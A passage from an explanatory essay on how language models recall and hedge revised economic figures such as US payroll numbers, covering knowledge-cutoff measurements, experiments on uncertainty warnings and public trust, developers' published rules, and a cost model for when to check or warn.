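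These leaks don't necessarily improve a forecast measurably. Arunkumar and colleagues used models to read Federal Reserve documents and fed the results into a separate forecast of current GDP growth. With models that could have learned the outcomes in training, the forecast error was between 3.4 percent lower and 0.9 percent higher than with a reader that couldn't have. With only 50 quarters of data, the comparison couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about 9 to 13 percent.

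### Stated and actual cutoffs

If a model can't recall a figure's vintage, its knowledge cutoff might at least limit how new the figure can be. But developers don't always state a cutoff, and those who do may give more than one date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, a November 2026 paper, found no public cutoff for DeepSeek-V3.2. For GPT-4 Turbo, Alam and colleagues found April 2023 in OpenAI's launch announcement and December 2023 in its documentation. The two dates may belong to different versions of the model.

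The training text may also contain little from the last months before the cutoff. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, measured this with 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025, chosen so that a model could hardly answer them from text written before the event. An AI grader scored each answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical method searched the scores, in date order, for sudden drops. The researchers also asked the models what their cutoffs were.

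The last two rows come from the project's online leaderboard, which has no self-reported cutoffs for those models.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Drops in knowledge of news |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apr 2024 | Sep 2022 | Sep 2023, Mar 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
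| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Aug 2025 | – | Aug 2022, Jan 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Jan 2025 | – | Dec 2024 |

The models' own answers about their cutoffs were often the least accurate. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, which is the stated cutoff of the much older GPT-3.5, perhaps because its training text contained many of that model's statements about itself. A model that dates its figures by its own stated cutoff could therefore date them years too early.

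Some models' knowledge faded well before the cutoff dates their developers stated. On Pęzik and colleagues' leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 1.50 on questions about December 2024 but 0.21 on questions about March 2025, five months before its stated cutoff. A drop can reflect refusals as well as missing knowledge, because models often refuse questions about events after the cutoff they were trained to give.

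Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in the Federal Reserve test, shows the same pattern with economic data. Its average news score fell from 1.68 for 2022 to 1.46 for 2023, then to 0.17 for April 2024, its stated cutoff. Crane and colleagues found that its errors for most of the four economic series roughly doubled over the year before the cutoff. They had data for only a few quarters, but their explanation is plausible: news stories about a figure appear at once, while books and academic papers that discuss it come out months or years later. Revisions also arrive late, so a model's training data may include the first estimate for a recent quarter but little or nothing about the revised one.

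New collections of training data can also contain old text. Pęzik and colleagues credit this finding to *Dated Data* (2024), by Jeffrey Cheng and others, which estimated "effective cutoffs" from how well a model predicts text from different dates. These often differed from the stated cutoffs, partly because recent copies of the web contain a lot of outdated material and developers had failed to remove duplicates.

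Arunkumar and colleagues searched OLMo-2's main training collection, which its developers have made searchable, for distinctive phrases from the Federal Reserve's policy statements and meeting minutes. The latest document they found was from 2 November 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff. Up to 2022, the collection contained phrases from 183 of 189 short policy statements but only 69 of 183 sets of minutes. Headline figures may likewise be better covered than the less widely copied tables of revisions, though nobody tested that.

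*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff, because the real cutoff may be up to a few months later and because instructions the developer adds after training can contain newer facts. It recommends the model's release date as a firmer upper limit, provided that the developer hasn't updated those instructions since. The release date rules out vintages published later, but it doesn't identify which earlier vintage the model recalled.

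### Newer models

Cutoffs have moved forward since the Federal Reserve test, but not uniformly. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a comparison on a personal website, lists December 2025 for GPT-5.5, January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and January 2025 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026. If those dates are right, none of the three was trained on the figure of 67,000 jobs for March 2025, which BLS first published in February 2026, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was trained on no official figure for that month. According to the site, Anthropic publishes two dates, one for the end of the training data and an earlier one up to which the model's knowledge is most reliable. The earlier date is more useful for judging whether a model is likely to have learned a revision.

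No one seems to have published a repeat of the vintage test on a 2026 model. The nearest evidence is from *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), which used gpt-6-luna to simulate consumers' survey answers. The researchers gave the model a month's prices, policy settings and headlines with the dates removed, then asked for the level of the University of Michigan's consumer index. Its answers were within 2.2 points of the official value on average. The model therefore still had information about the period without the dates.

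But the simulation's forecasts didn't appear to rely on that memory. They followed the actual changes in the index rather than the model's recall errors. In the third of months with the largest moves, the simulation beat a forecast of no change by 1.63 points when the model couldn't recall the index, and by only 0.17 points when it could.

This experiment tested whether a newer model could recall an index, not whether it could tell one vintage from another. Payroll figures would allow a direct test because BLS publishes several dated estimates for the same month. Researchers could ask a model with a December 2025 cutoff for the first, second and third estimates of March 2025 job growth, in separate conversations, and keep every answer instead of an average. If the model knew the vintages, it would give 228,000, 185,000 and 120,000. Giving 228,000 each time would point to an outdated memory.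 Answers scattered between the published estimates would be better evidence of blending than the averages from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

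## What readers do with warnings about revision

A model that can't identify which release its figure came from can still warn that the agency may have revised it. Some people think this helps readers, who would otherwise take the number as settled. Others think it makes readers distrust good statistics without giving them anything they can use. Statisticians debated this long before chatbots, and researchers have tested both views on thousands of people.

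### False certainty and the fear of doubt

The economist Charles Manski makes the best-known case for warnings. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics* (2015), he argues that when an agency publishes a bare number, readers may think it is free of error or may guess the size of the error wrongly. In a column for VoxEU, he adds that agencies may acknowledge errors in technical documents but typically don't give their size, and hardly mention them in news releases. Governments, firms and individuals then make decisions using numbers that look more certain than they are.

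The opposing worry is that people will lose trust in a source that admits uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) cites a report by the US National Academies, which held that people dislike uncertainty and may attribute it to poor science. It also cites earlier studies in which some respondents took a stated range as a sign of honesty and others took it as a sign of incompetence.

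### Ranges and verbal warnings

Van der Bles and colleagues then ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Everyone saw a single number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. One group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and another saw a sentence saying that the number was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. The table shows the average ratings, with trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

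| Text shown | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust with the range could be due to chance, but the drop with the verbal warning could not. Pooling the first four experiments gives a similar result. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.03, while a verbal warning lowered them by 0.55 and 0.21.

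Van der Bles and colleagues point out that someone who thought the count was exact has good reason to trust it less after learning otherwise. Lower trust is harmful when people distrust a number more than its errors justify. The verbal warning probably caused some of this excess distrust, because it left readers to imagine the size of the error, while the range put unemployment within about 5 percent of the estimate.

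Readers weren't good at judging the size of a range, though. In the second experiment, 877 people saw ranges of different widths, the widest four times as wide as the narrowest, or were told that the number could be "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. The size made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed. People noticed the range, but without something to compare it with, they may not have known whether it was wide. This is a problem for revision warnings, which are partly meant to show readers which series are revised a lot and which are hardly revised.

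A third experiment compared eight ways of reporting a fall in unemployment of 116,000. Writing "an estimated 116,000" had no effect, even on how certain readers thought the number was. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" made the number seem less certain without a significant loss of trust. Adding "±99,000", which describes the same interval, lowered trust by about half a point. That difference may not be reliable, since the "±" format didn't significantly reduce trust in a fourth experiment, on migration to the UK. In that experiment, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less overall but reacted to the warnings in much the same way as everyone else.

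The last experiment ran on the BBC News website on 15 October 2019. Each visitor read that unemployment had risen to 3.9 percent, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to an estimated 3.9 percent "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, the range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (3.56 against 3.31) and had no detectable effect on trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers had chosen to take part and already thought well of the statisticians, so the test is weak evidence about people who distrust official figures.

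### A test with revised GDP

The unemployment ranges described sampling error, not revision. Sampling error comes from questioning only some households. Galvão and Mitchell (2022), in *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, tested warnings about revision. They surveyed 3,045 UK adults in November 2018, just after the Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported annual growth of 1.5 percent, and 4,201 in August 2020, after it reported a fall of 21.7 percent.

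One group saw only the ONS estimate, and a second saw it with "about" before the number. A third also read "But this estimate is likely to be revised as updated information becomes available." Further groups got that sentence with a numerical range or a chart. In 2018, for example, the range was 0.8 to 2.2 percent, with a 60 percent chance that growth would end up within it. The researchers based these ranges on past revisions, which had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points over the four years after the first release.

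Most people in the group without a warning knew that GDP figures were uncertain but had little idea by how much, which is one of Manski's two mistakes. On average, they gave the number about a fifty-fifty chance of being exactly right. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the chance that a revised figure is still exactly 1.5 percent is only about 5 percent. When asked how high and how low growth could be without surprising them, they gave ranges that averaged 2.8 points wide in 2018 and 12.0 points in 2020. A range that covered 90 percent of past revisions would be about 2.6 points wide.

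The table shows how four of the treatments changed the answers. The first two rows are about the chance that growth was really within 0.3 points of the estimate. The correct answer, out of seven options, was 30 percent.

| Result | No warning | "About" | "Likely to be revised" | Revision sentence and range | Revision sentence and bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right probability, 2018 | 10% | −1 | 0 | +4 | +3 |
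| Right probability, 2020 | 10% | +2 | +4 | +7 | +7 |
| Width of people's own range, 2020 (points) | 12.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −3.5 | −1.8 |
| Blamed revisions on vested interests, 2018 | 26% | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Blamed revisions on vested interests, 2020 | 22% | 0 | −1 | −1 | +3 |

The sentence about revision had no measurable effect in 2018 and a small one in 2020. Adding numbers worked better, but even the best result, 17 percent, is hardly above the 14 percent expected from picking an option at random. The third row is more encouraging. In the middle of the pandemic, people imagined far larger errors than the record supported, and seeing a numerical range made their own ranges narrower. A numerical warning can therefore reassure people as well as worry them. It can also reassure them too much, because revisions tend to be larger at turning points, and Galvão and Mitchell expected this for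 the pandemic.

The numerical warnings mostly helped people who had heard of the ONS, trusted it and knew what GDP measures. They had little or no effect on the accuracy of everyone else's probability estimates, and the purely verbal warnings made those estimates worse.

Galvão and Mitchell conclude that warnings don't reduce trust in the ONS, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They asked people directly about trust only before showing the warning, so they had to infer its effect from a later question about why the ONS revises GDP. Everyone, including the group without a warning, read in that question that revisions happen regularly. If learning about revisions reduces trust, trust would have fallen in every group, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the drop. The estimates also have standard errors of about 3 percentage points, so it is hard to rule out an effect of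 5 points in either direction.

In April 2020 the ONS proposed publishing ranges around its GDP estimates, drawing on the 2019 version of *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, which Galvão and Mitchell wrote with Johnny Runge. Galvão and Mitchell then tested the proposed chart, which put ranges around two years of past growth rates. Unlike the other numerical formats, the chart didn't bring people's probability estimates closer to the record.

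*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) returned to the question during the pandemic, with 10,519 people in several countries. It describes a growing body of research in which statistical uncertainty doesn't undermine credibility. Nobody seems to have replicated the study since 2024, when many more people were getting their figures from chatbots.

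### Revisions as evidence of rigging

On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of May and June job growth by a combined 258,000. The same day, President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED" to make Republicans look bad. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) says the administration has never presented any evidence of manipulation or incompetence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says he doesn’t trust the jobs data* (2025) called the revisions unusually large, but reported that many factors make such updates necessary and that rigging the data would be difficult.

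Trump also cited older revisions as proof of bias. One post accused BLS of overstating job growth in March 2024 by about 818,000. That number was the preliminary benchmark revision, which BLS had replaced with 598,000 months before the post. The post also misread the revision, which applied to the level of employment in March 2024, not to that month's growth.

BLS had marked the May and June estimates as preliminary, but that didn't prevent the accusation. One politician's reaction is poor evidence of how ordinary readers take such labels, and surveys are better evidence. The American Statistical Association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2025) reports four rounds of interviews with about 1,100 US adults each.

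| Share of adults, 2025 | Late June | Late July | Late August | Late September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tend to trust federal statistics | 57% | not asked | 55% | 52% |
| Agree that they are generally accurate | 40% | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Agree that they are often biased | 29% | 20% | 28% | 29% |

Three weeks after the dismissal, trust and belief in accuracy were close to their June levels. The larger fall came between August and September, but by then BLS had also announced a preliminary benchmark cut of 911,000 jobs, and the surveys can't separate the effects of the two events. The drop in trust from June to September could be chance (p = 0.11), though the drop in perceived accuracy probably isn't (p = 0.01). Belief in bias (third row) rose eight points between July and August, but only back to its June level, so it would be easy to find an effect by choosing the wrong baseline.

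Among people with postgraduate education, trust fell from 86 to 76 percent, the largest drop of any education group. They may have feared future interference rather than believed past figures were rigged, but the survey included no question about this. Response rates were also very low, at 2.3 to 3.3 percent in 2025, according to the American Statistical Association's *AmeriSpeak Panel Study of Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2026).

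These trust figures have changed since publication. The American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics* now gives 55 percent instead of 57 for June 2025, and 51 percent for September 2026. A December 2025 story in The Philadelphia Inquirer still gives 57 percent for June 2025.

A YouGov poll from 1 to 4 August 2025 found that 42 percent of Americans trusted federal economic data and 45 percent distrusted them. Trust was eight points lower than in March, but the poll began on the day President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so some of that fall probably came earlier. In a separate YouGov survey, 50 percent disapproved of the dismissal and 27 percent approved. Suspicion also depended on who was president. Under Biden, more Republicans than Democrats thought the government was undercounting the unemployed, and under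 Trump it was the other way round. A note about revisions beside a number is unlikely to reduce this partisan suspicion much.

Bloom and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the revision from that of the dismissal. They used an index that counts newspaper articles about economic policy uncertainty. It averaged 251.2 in the week before 1 August and 378.0 in the week from that day. For earlier jobs reports since 1985, they fitted

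change in ln(index) = −0.25 + 0.023 × ln(size of revision)

Doubling the size of a revision raises the index by only about 1.6 percent. By this estimate, the August revision accounts for about 8 of the 127 points. Bloom and colleagues attribute between 22 and 83 points to the dismissal, depending on how they count news stories. The index measures press coverage, not readers' beliefs, but for forty years even large revisions had apparently caused little alarm by themselves.

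### Uncertainty in AI answers

Experiments on chatbots have mostly tested whether people can tell from an answer how likely it is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 301 people and answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions. Participants saw a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. They overestimated that chance when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, so a long note about sources and methods might increase trust in a wrong figure.

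The researchers also had the models write explanations in language of low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This remedy works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Elbadry and colleagues found that this is often not the case for outdated facts. A model that learned 228,000 for March 2025 from thousands of news stories could honestly report high confidence in that figure, and a reader would have less reason to check it.

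Models don't reliably match their words to their confidence. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) found that the models it tested nearly always answered decisively, even when they were internally uncertain. Asking them to express doubt produced some hedges, but these didn't line up well with the real uncertainty. The paper also cites a user study by Kim and colleagues in which expressions of uncertainty reduced people's overreliance on a model. If readers respond to hedges this way, badly placed ones will lead them to doubt some right answers and accept some wrong ones.

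Readers might also treat a warning as a substitute for the check it is meant to prompt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on individual words or word pieces, on the relations stated in an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marking words or word pieces made people agree with the AI more often. Marking relations made them click fewer links and run fewer web searches, and they reported relying more on the AI, including its information about uncertainty. Marking relations or the whole answer also made people less confident in their own final answers. If the same happens with economic figures, a revision note could make readers feel that someone has already checked the figures.

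No one seems to have directly tested Tebrake's fear that people ignore standard disclaimers. The nearest evidence is that readers barely registered the words "estimated" and "about". A fixed line under every chatbot answer also looks the same beside an interest rate that nobody revises and a payroll figure that BLS will change next month, so even a reader who takes it seriously can't use it to decide which number to check.

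### From agencies to chatbots

Numbers probably also work better than vague words when a chatbot reports a figure it has just looked up. It can identify the release and use the agency's record of past revisions to give the same sort of range that Galvão and Mitchell tested. It would still have to explain whether the range is wide or narrow for that kind of statistic, because readers in the British experiments drew little from its width.

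The range of 0.8 to 2.2 percent made sense because the ONS knew that 1.5 percent was its first estimate. If a model answering from memory can't identify its figure as a first estimate, a later one or a blend of several, it can't determine which record of revisions applies. A standard warning can then mislead readers. For example, "228,000, subject to revision" was accurate in April 2025, but today it suggests that the revision is still to come, when BLS has already replaced the number three times.

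A warning may also affect whom readers distrust. In the experiments on official statistics, the doubt was about the agency's estimate, and the researchers asked about trust in the agency's staff. With a chatbot, the estimate itself may be wrong, or the model may have recalled it incorrectly. "This figure may be inaccurate" doesn't distinguish between the two, so a reader could blame BLS for the model's error. None of these experiments measured whether readers misplace blame in this way, or whether people who saw a warning went on to find the newer figure.

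## When to warn and what to say

Companies that build chatbots have published some of their rules about outdated information. In the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells a model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The model should consider how unsure it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do. OpenAI lists outdated information among the causes of uncertainty and suggests wording such as "If my information is up to date".

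OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. The Spec's wording may have changed since October 2025, because OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update on 18 August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

### What the written rules ask for

OpenAI ranks responses to a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It is unclear where an outdated figure belongs in this ranking. Suppose someone asks how many jobs the US added in March 2025, and a model replies, "I think it was 228,000". A grader who counts outdated answers as wrong would rank this reply fourth, below no answer. The reply "The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported 228,000" is true, so it could rank much higher, but it still doesn't give the user the current figure of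 67,000.

The Spec's example of an outdated figure is the population of Paraguay. OpenAI approves of searching the web and answering 6,972,807 as of 8 January 2025, a figure that a website derived from United Nations data. It rejects 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, as probably out of date. But the first number is 14 percent higher than the second. To explain that gap, Paraguay's population would have had to grow by about 4.5 percent a year for three years, far faster than most countries grow. Most of the gap is probably due to the difference between a census count and an estimate. The rejected answer is wrong to call a census figure the "current" population, but its number isn't obviously less reliable.

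OpenAI's rule about exact strings is a better guide to economic figures. A hash is a fixed string of characters that a program computes from a text. OpenAI lets a model give the hash of "hello" from memory, because it appears all over the web, but wants the model to recommend a computing tool for the hash of "gremlin". The test is whether the model has learned the exact characters. Payroll figures need a further test because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) can revise a number after a model has learned it exactly, while the hash of "hello" never changes.

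Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the end of June 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff. In the same prompt, Anthropic instructs the model to answer questions about current news or officeholders with the latest information it has, add that this may be outdated, and point to web search. If the model can't verify a specific figure, it should say so next to the figure. If it has no real basis for one, it should say that it doesn't know.

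Anthropic therefore has different instructions for outdated answers and invented ones, in line with the second of the four views. OpenAI's Paraguay example is closer to the first and fourth views, since OpenAI rejects the older number and approves of looking up a newer one. Both companies direct models or users to search when memory may be out of date. The view that the fault is a missing date has had less influence. OpenAI's approved answers include a baseball roster "as of August 2023", but neither company, in its passage on uncertainty, asks models to name the release a statistic came from.

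Anthropic also tells the model to warn users wherever its knowledge "could be superseded". Taken literally, that covers nearly every economic statistic, including annual inflation rates, which BLS barely revises. In the same prompt, Anthropic asks the model to keep caveats brief and mention the cutoff only when relevant, so the model has to judge which risks are worth mentioning.

Sometimes Anthropic supplies the newer fact in the model's prompt. The programmer Simon Willison, who compares the published prompts, notes that the one for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president, because otherwise the model would have denied it. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which had a later cutoff. Willison also quotes a prompt for Claude Opus 5 with a notice about export controls imposed after that model's cutoff. In the notice, Anthropic warns that things may have changed since, and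 instructs the model to search for newer information if it can and otherwise to suggest Anthropic's website. This works for a few prominent events, but nobody could list every revised statistic in a prompt.

The published prompts are also incomplete. According to a reply Willison got from Claude, Anthropic adds separate instructions for web search and citations when those features are on, so the public can't check whether Anthropic asks the model for release dates when it looks up a figure.

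### Weighing the risk against the cost

Checking or warning is worthwhile when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer has changed, L is the harm of relying on the old one, and c is the cost of the check or of a longer answer. The cost of a warning includes the reader's time and any trust lost in figures that were right.

OpenAI's two considerations correspond to p and L. Its ranking also implies a cost, since it puts a hedged right answer below a confident right one. If each result had a numerical value, a model should hedge when

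p × (gain from hedging a wrong answer) > (1 − p) × (loss from hedging a right one)

where p is now the chance that the answer is wrong for any reason. If hedging a wrong answer saves the user four times as much as a needless hedge costs, the model should hedge whenever p is above 20 percent. OpenAI gives only the order of the results, so a developer would have to decide how far apart they are.

A check and a warning also differ in how much harm they prevent. A check helps if the search finds the current figure, and a warning helps if the reader acts on it. Let s and r be the chances of each:

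check if s × p × L > cost of checking
warn if r × p × L > cost of warning

Suppose a number in a client's report has a 30 percent chance of being outdated, and would cost $20 to fix if it were. If s is 0.9 and r is 0.2, a search is worth $5.40 and a warning $1.20. These values are invented, but r is probably low for vague warnings, since readers in the experiments barely reacted to words like "about". A search costing a few cents would easily be better than a warning, unless it was likely to find an outdated page.

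The developer pays for the search, while the user suffers the harm. A developer that counted only its own costs would check too rarely.

If a system can check only some answers, it should choose those with the highest p × L. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that looked up one answer in five. Their simulation counted every error equally, so it could rank answers by p alone. Their results also suggest that p should be estimated separately from the model's confidence. In the six models they tested, the probe for changed facts used almost entirely different information from the probes for correctness and uncertainty. The overlap between its weights and theirs was never above 0.09, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction.

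A model that can search should use it to account for past changes to a figure, and warn readers only about changes that may still come, since a search can't find those.

### How long a fact lasts

For a fact that an event can replace, such as the name of an officeholder, a simple estimate of p is

p = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

where the rate is the average number of changes a year and the time runs from the date of the model's information to the date of the question. If an office changes hands every four years on average, the rate is 0.25. After 18 months,

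p = 1 − exp(−0.25 × 1.5) = 0.31

so there is a 31 percent chance that someone else now holds the office.

Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 as the end of the training data for Claude Fable 5, July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and August 2023 for Claude Opus 3. For a question asked in early December 2026, the formula gives a 19 percent chance of a change since the end of Fable 5's data, 29 percent for Haiku 4.5 and 56 percent for Opus 3. The true chances are somewhat higher because models tend to learn less about the last months before their cutoffs.

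The formula assumes that a change is equally likely on any day, however long the current holder has served. That may be reasonable for a football coach, but it is wrong for a US president, who normally leaves on a fixed date. The schedule is a much better guide there than an average rate. This is also true of the unemployment rate, which is released once a month. A month after one release, a newer figure is almost certainly out, but the formula puts the chance at only 63 percent.

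### Whether models can judge how often answers change

Most questions have no such calendar, so a model would have to estimate how soon the answer will change. Researchers worked on related problems before chatbots. Evaluations in 2014 and 2016 sorted search queries into those about the past, recent events, the future or no particular time. Wenzel and Jatowt later predicted when statements would go out of date, and Yang and colleagues predicted how long facts would last. In RecencyQA, a 2026 test by Piryani and colleagues, a model reads a question and rates how soon its answer is likely to change on a twelve-step scale.

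Piryani and colleagues made their answer key by asking another model, Llama 3.3, about each question 13 times and keeping the most common reply. Six graduate students then labelled a sample of 240 questions, with three students on each. Their majority choice matched the key 76 percent of the time and was within one step of it 81 percent of the time. A model could therefore lose points for a sensible answer.

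The table shows how two of the six tested models did, in percent, under three kinds of prompt.

| Model | Prompt | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | Question only | 40 | 65 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | With worked examples | 52 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | Step-by-step reasoning | 39 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | Question only | 37 | 76 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | With worked examples | 50 | 78 |
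| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | Step-by-step reasoning | 43 | 81 |

The best exact score of any model is 52 percent, and the best score within one step is 81 percent. All six are modest open models by late-2026 standards, so the leading models may do better.

An error of one step, such as choosing "within a year" instead of "within a few years", can still change the decision. If a model assumes that an office changes hands every year rather than every four years, its estimate of p, the probability that the office has changed hands after 18 months, is 78 percent instead of 31 percent.

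For 1,121 of the 4,031 questions, the right step depends on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but not between them. Adding a short description of the situation raised Gemma's accuracy on these questions from 41.5 to 49.4 percent. Piryani and colleagues also tested Gemma on each question twice, using descriptions that called for different steps. Gemma was right 47 percent of the time with one description and 45 percent with the other, but got both right only 15 percent of the time. That is below the 21 percent expected if the two results were unrelated, so Gemma probably often chose the same step for both.

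Economic statistics fit this scale poorly. BLS publishes the US inflation rate once a month whatever the state of the economy, and instability affects how far the rate moves. Piryani and colleagues suggest instead that the answer to a question about inflation may change more often when the economy is unstable. The scale also measures the time until an answer first changes and ignores the size of the change, so a revision from 120,000 jobs to 119,000 would count the same as the one to 67,000.

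### Which part of a revised figure changes

The size of a revision matters more than whether there is one. Suppose an agency first reports quarterly growth of 0.3 percent, and its past revisions roughly follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The published decimal changes if the revision is larger than 0.05 points in either direction, a quarter of a standard deviation, which happens about 80 percent of the time. Growth turns into decline only if the agency revises it down by more than 0.3 points, or 1.5 standard deviations, which happens about 7 percent of the time.

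The same calculation works for other claims that a user might take from the figure.

| Claim | Chance that revision makes it false |
|---|---|
| Growth was 0.3 percent | 80% |
| Growth was between 0.1 and 0.5 percent | 32% |
| Growth was slower than the previous quarter's 0.5 percent | 24% |
| The economy grew | 7% |
| Growth was below 1 percent | Under 0.1% |

The third row assumes that the agency revises both quarters by similar amounts and that the two revisions are unrelated. If the revisions tend to go in the same direction, the chance is lower.

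A warning should address the part of the claim that the user relies on. Someone copying growth rates into a table should be told that the last digit will probably change. Someone who only wants to know whether the economy grew can usually do without a warning, since the risk that a revision will change the answer is only 7 percent. But an investor with a large bet on the answer may need a warning even at 7 percent, because they would lose much more if it were wrong. "This figure may be revised" is too vague to help these users, because it could describe an 80 percent risk or a 7 percent one.

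The right warning also depends on the number. Revisions to US annualized growth, from the first estimate to the latest, have had a standard deviation of 1.56 percentage points. If the first estimate is 4.0 percent, the chance that revisions turn growth into decline is about 0.5 percent. If the first estimate is 0.5 percent, that chance is about 37 percent. In the second case, a model that reports "the economy grew" should add that revisions could easily reverse this. The chances of a reversal are higher than these near turning points.

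The US payroll figure for March 2025 remained a gain after every revision, but revisions turned June's reported gain into a loss.

### One payroll question, five answers

Suppose someone asked in early December 2025 how many jobs the US had added in March of that year. The official figure was then 120,000, and BLS had announced a preliminary benchmark cut of 911,000 to the level of employment. The next official figure was 67,000, so we can judge how well each answer would have prepared the user for it. In the table, a model without search has the figure 228,000 from its training data, and a model with search finds the 120,000 figure and the announcement.

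| Kind of answer | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | 228,000. | 120,000. |
| General cutoff notice | 228,000. I may not know about events after mid-2025. | 120,000. I may not know about events after mid-2025. |
| Dated figure | BLS first reported 228,000, in April 2025. | 120,000, BLS's estimate since June 2025. |
| Dated figure with a revision range | BLS first reported 228,000, in April 2025. Revisions could move it by tens of thousands. | 120,000, BLS's estimate since June 2025. An announced revision will probably cut it to between 25,000 and 60,000 in February. |
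| Refusal with a pointer | I don't have a reliable figure. BLS's payroll tables have the current one. | I can't give a figure. BLS's payroll tables have the current one. |

If the model answers from memory with only a number, that number is 108,000 too high, and nothing in the answer would prompt the user to check it. A number found through search is correct that day, but giving it alone leaves out a large downward revision that BLS has already announced. OpenAI tells its models not to mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. A model that found the announcement and didn't mention it would come close to breaking that rule.

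The cutoff notice should warn that agencies may since have revised figures for months before the cutoff. March 2025 is before mid-2025, so a user could reasonably conclude that the notice doesn't apply to this question. Anthropic's list of training dates also warns that models may lack information about events after their cutoffs, but not that earlier figures may have changed. If the model used search, the notice is misleading because the figure came from a current source.

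A dated figure is much better if the date is right, and the word "first" suggests that there may be later estimates. But a model that blends several vintages of a figure can't reliably say which release its number came from. With search, the model could add "down from 228,000 at first", which would help anyone comparing the answer with an old news story. This follows OpenAI's advice on ambiguous questions. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the city in New York and mention that there are other Rochesters, rather than ask which one they mean. Similarly, it can give the latest figure and mention the first.

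The range is the hardest part to get right. Benchmark revisions over the past decade averaged 0.2 percent of total employment, or roughly 300,000 jobs. BLS spreads the revision over twelve months, so the typical effect on one month's gain is about 25,000. A range based on that record would have been 95,000 to 145,000, but the revised figure was 67,000, far outside it.

The announcement gives a better range. A cut of 911,000 spread over twelve months is 76,000 a month, which would reduce the March gain from 120,000 to 44,000. The previous year's preliminary benchmark moved by 220,000 before it became final, or 18,000 a month. The same movement in either direction gives a range of 26,000 to 62,000, which the table rounds. The official figure turned out to be 67,000, slightly above the range. The range was too narrow, as one might expect when its width is based on a single earlier case. Even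 so, its midpoint was 23,000 away from the official figure, compared with 53,000 for the unrevised figure.

OpenAI's default rule against percentages and confidence intervals needn't prevent such an answer, because the rule concerns the model's own uncertainty, and OpenAI allows ranges for uncertain quantities. Here the BLS estimate is uncertain, and the model would be as sure of the range as of the other facts it found.

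Giving the range from memory does more harm than good, because it presents past revisions as future ones and understates their size. A better version would be "BLS first reported 228,000, in April 2025, and has probably revised it since. Its payroll tables have the current figure." BLS eventually revises nearly every payroll figure, so p, the probability that the exact number has changed, is close to 1. A model without search should therefore include this warning whenever the number matters to the user.

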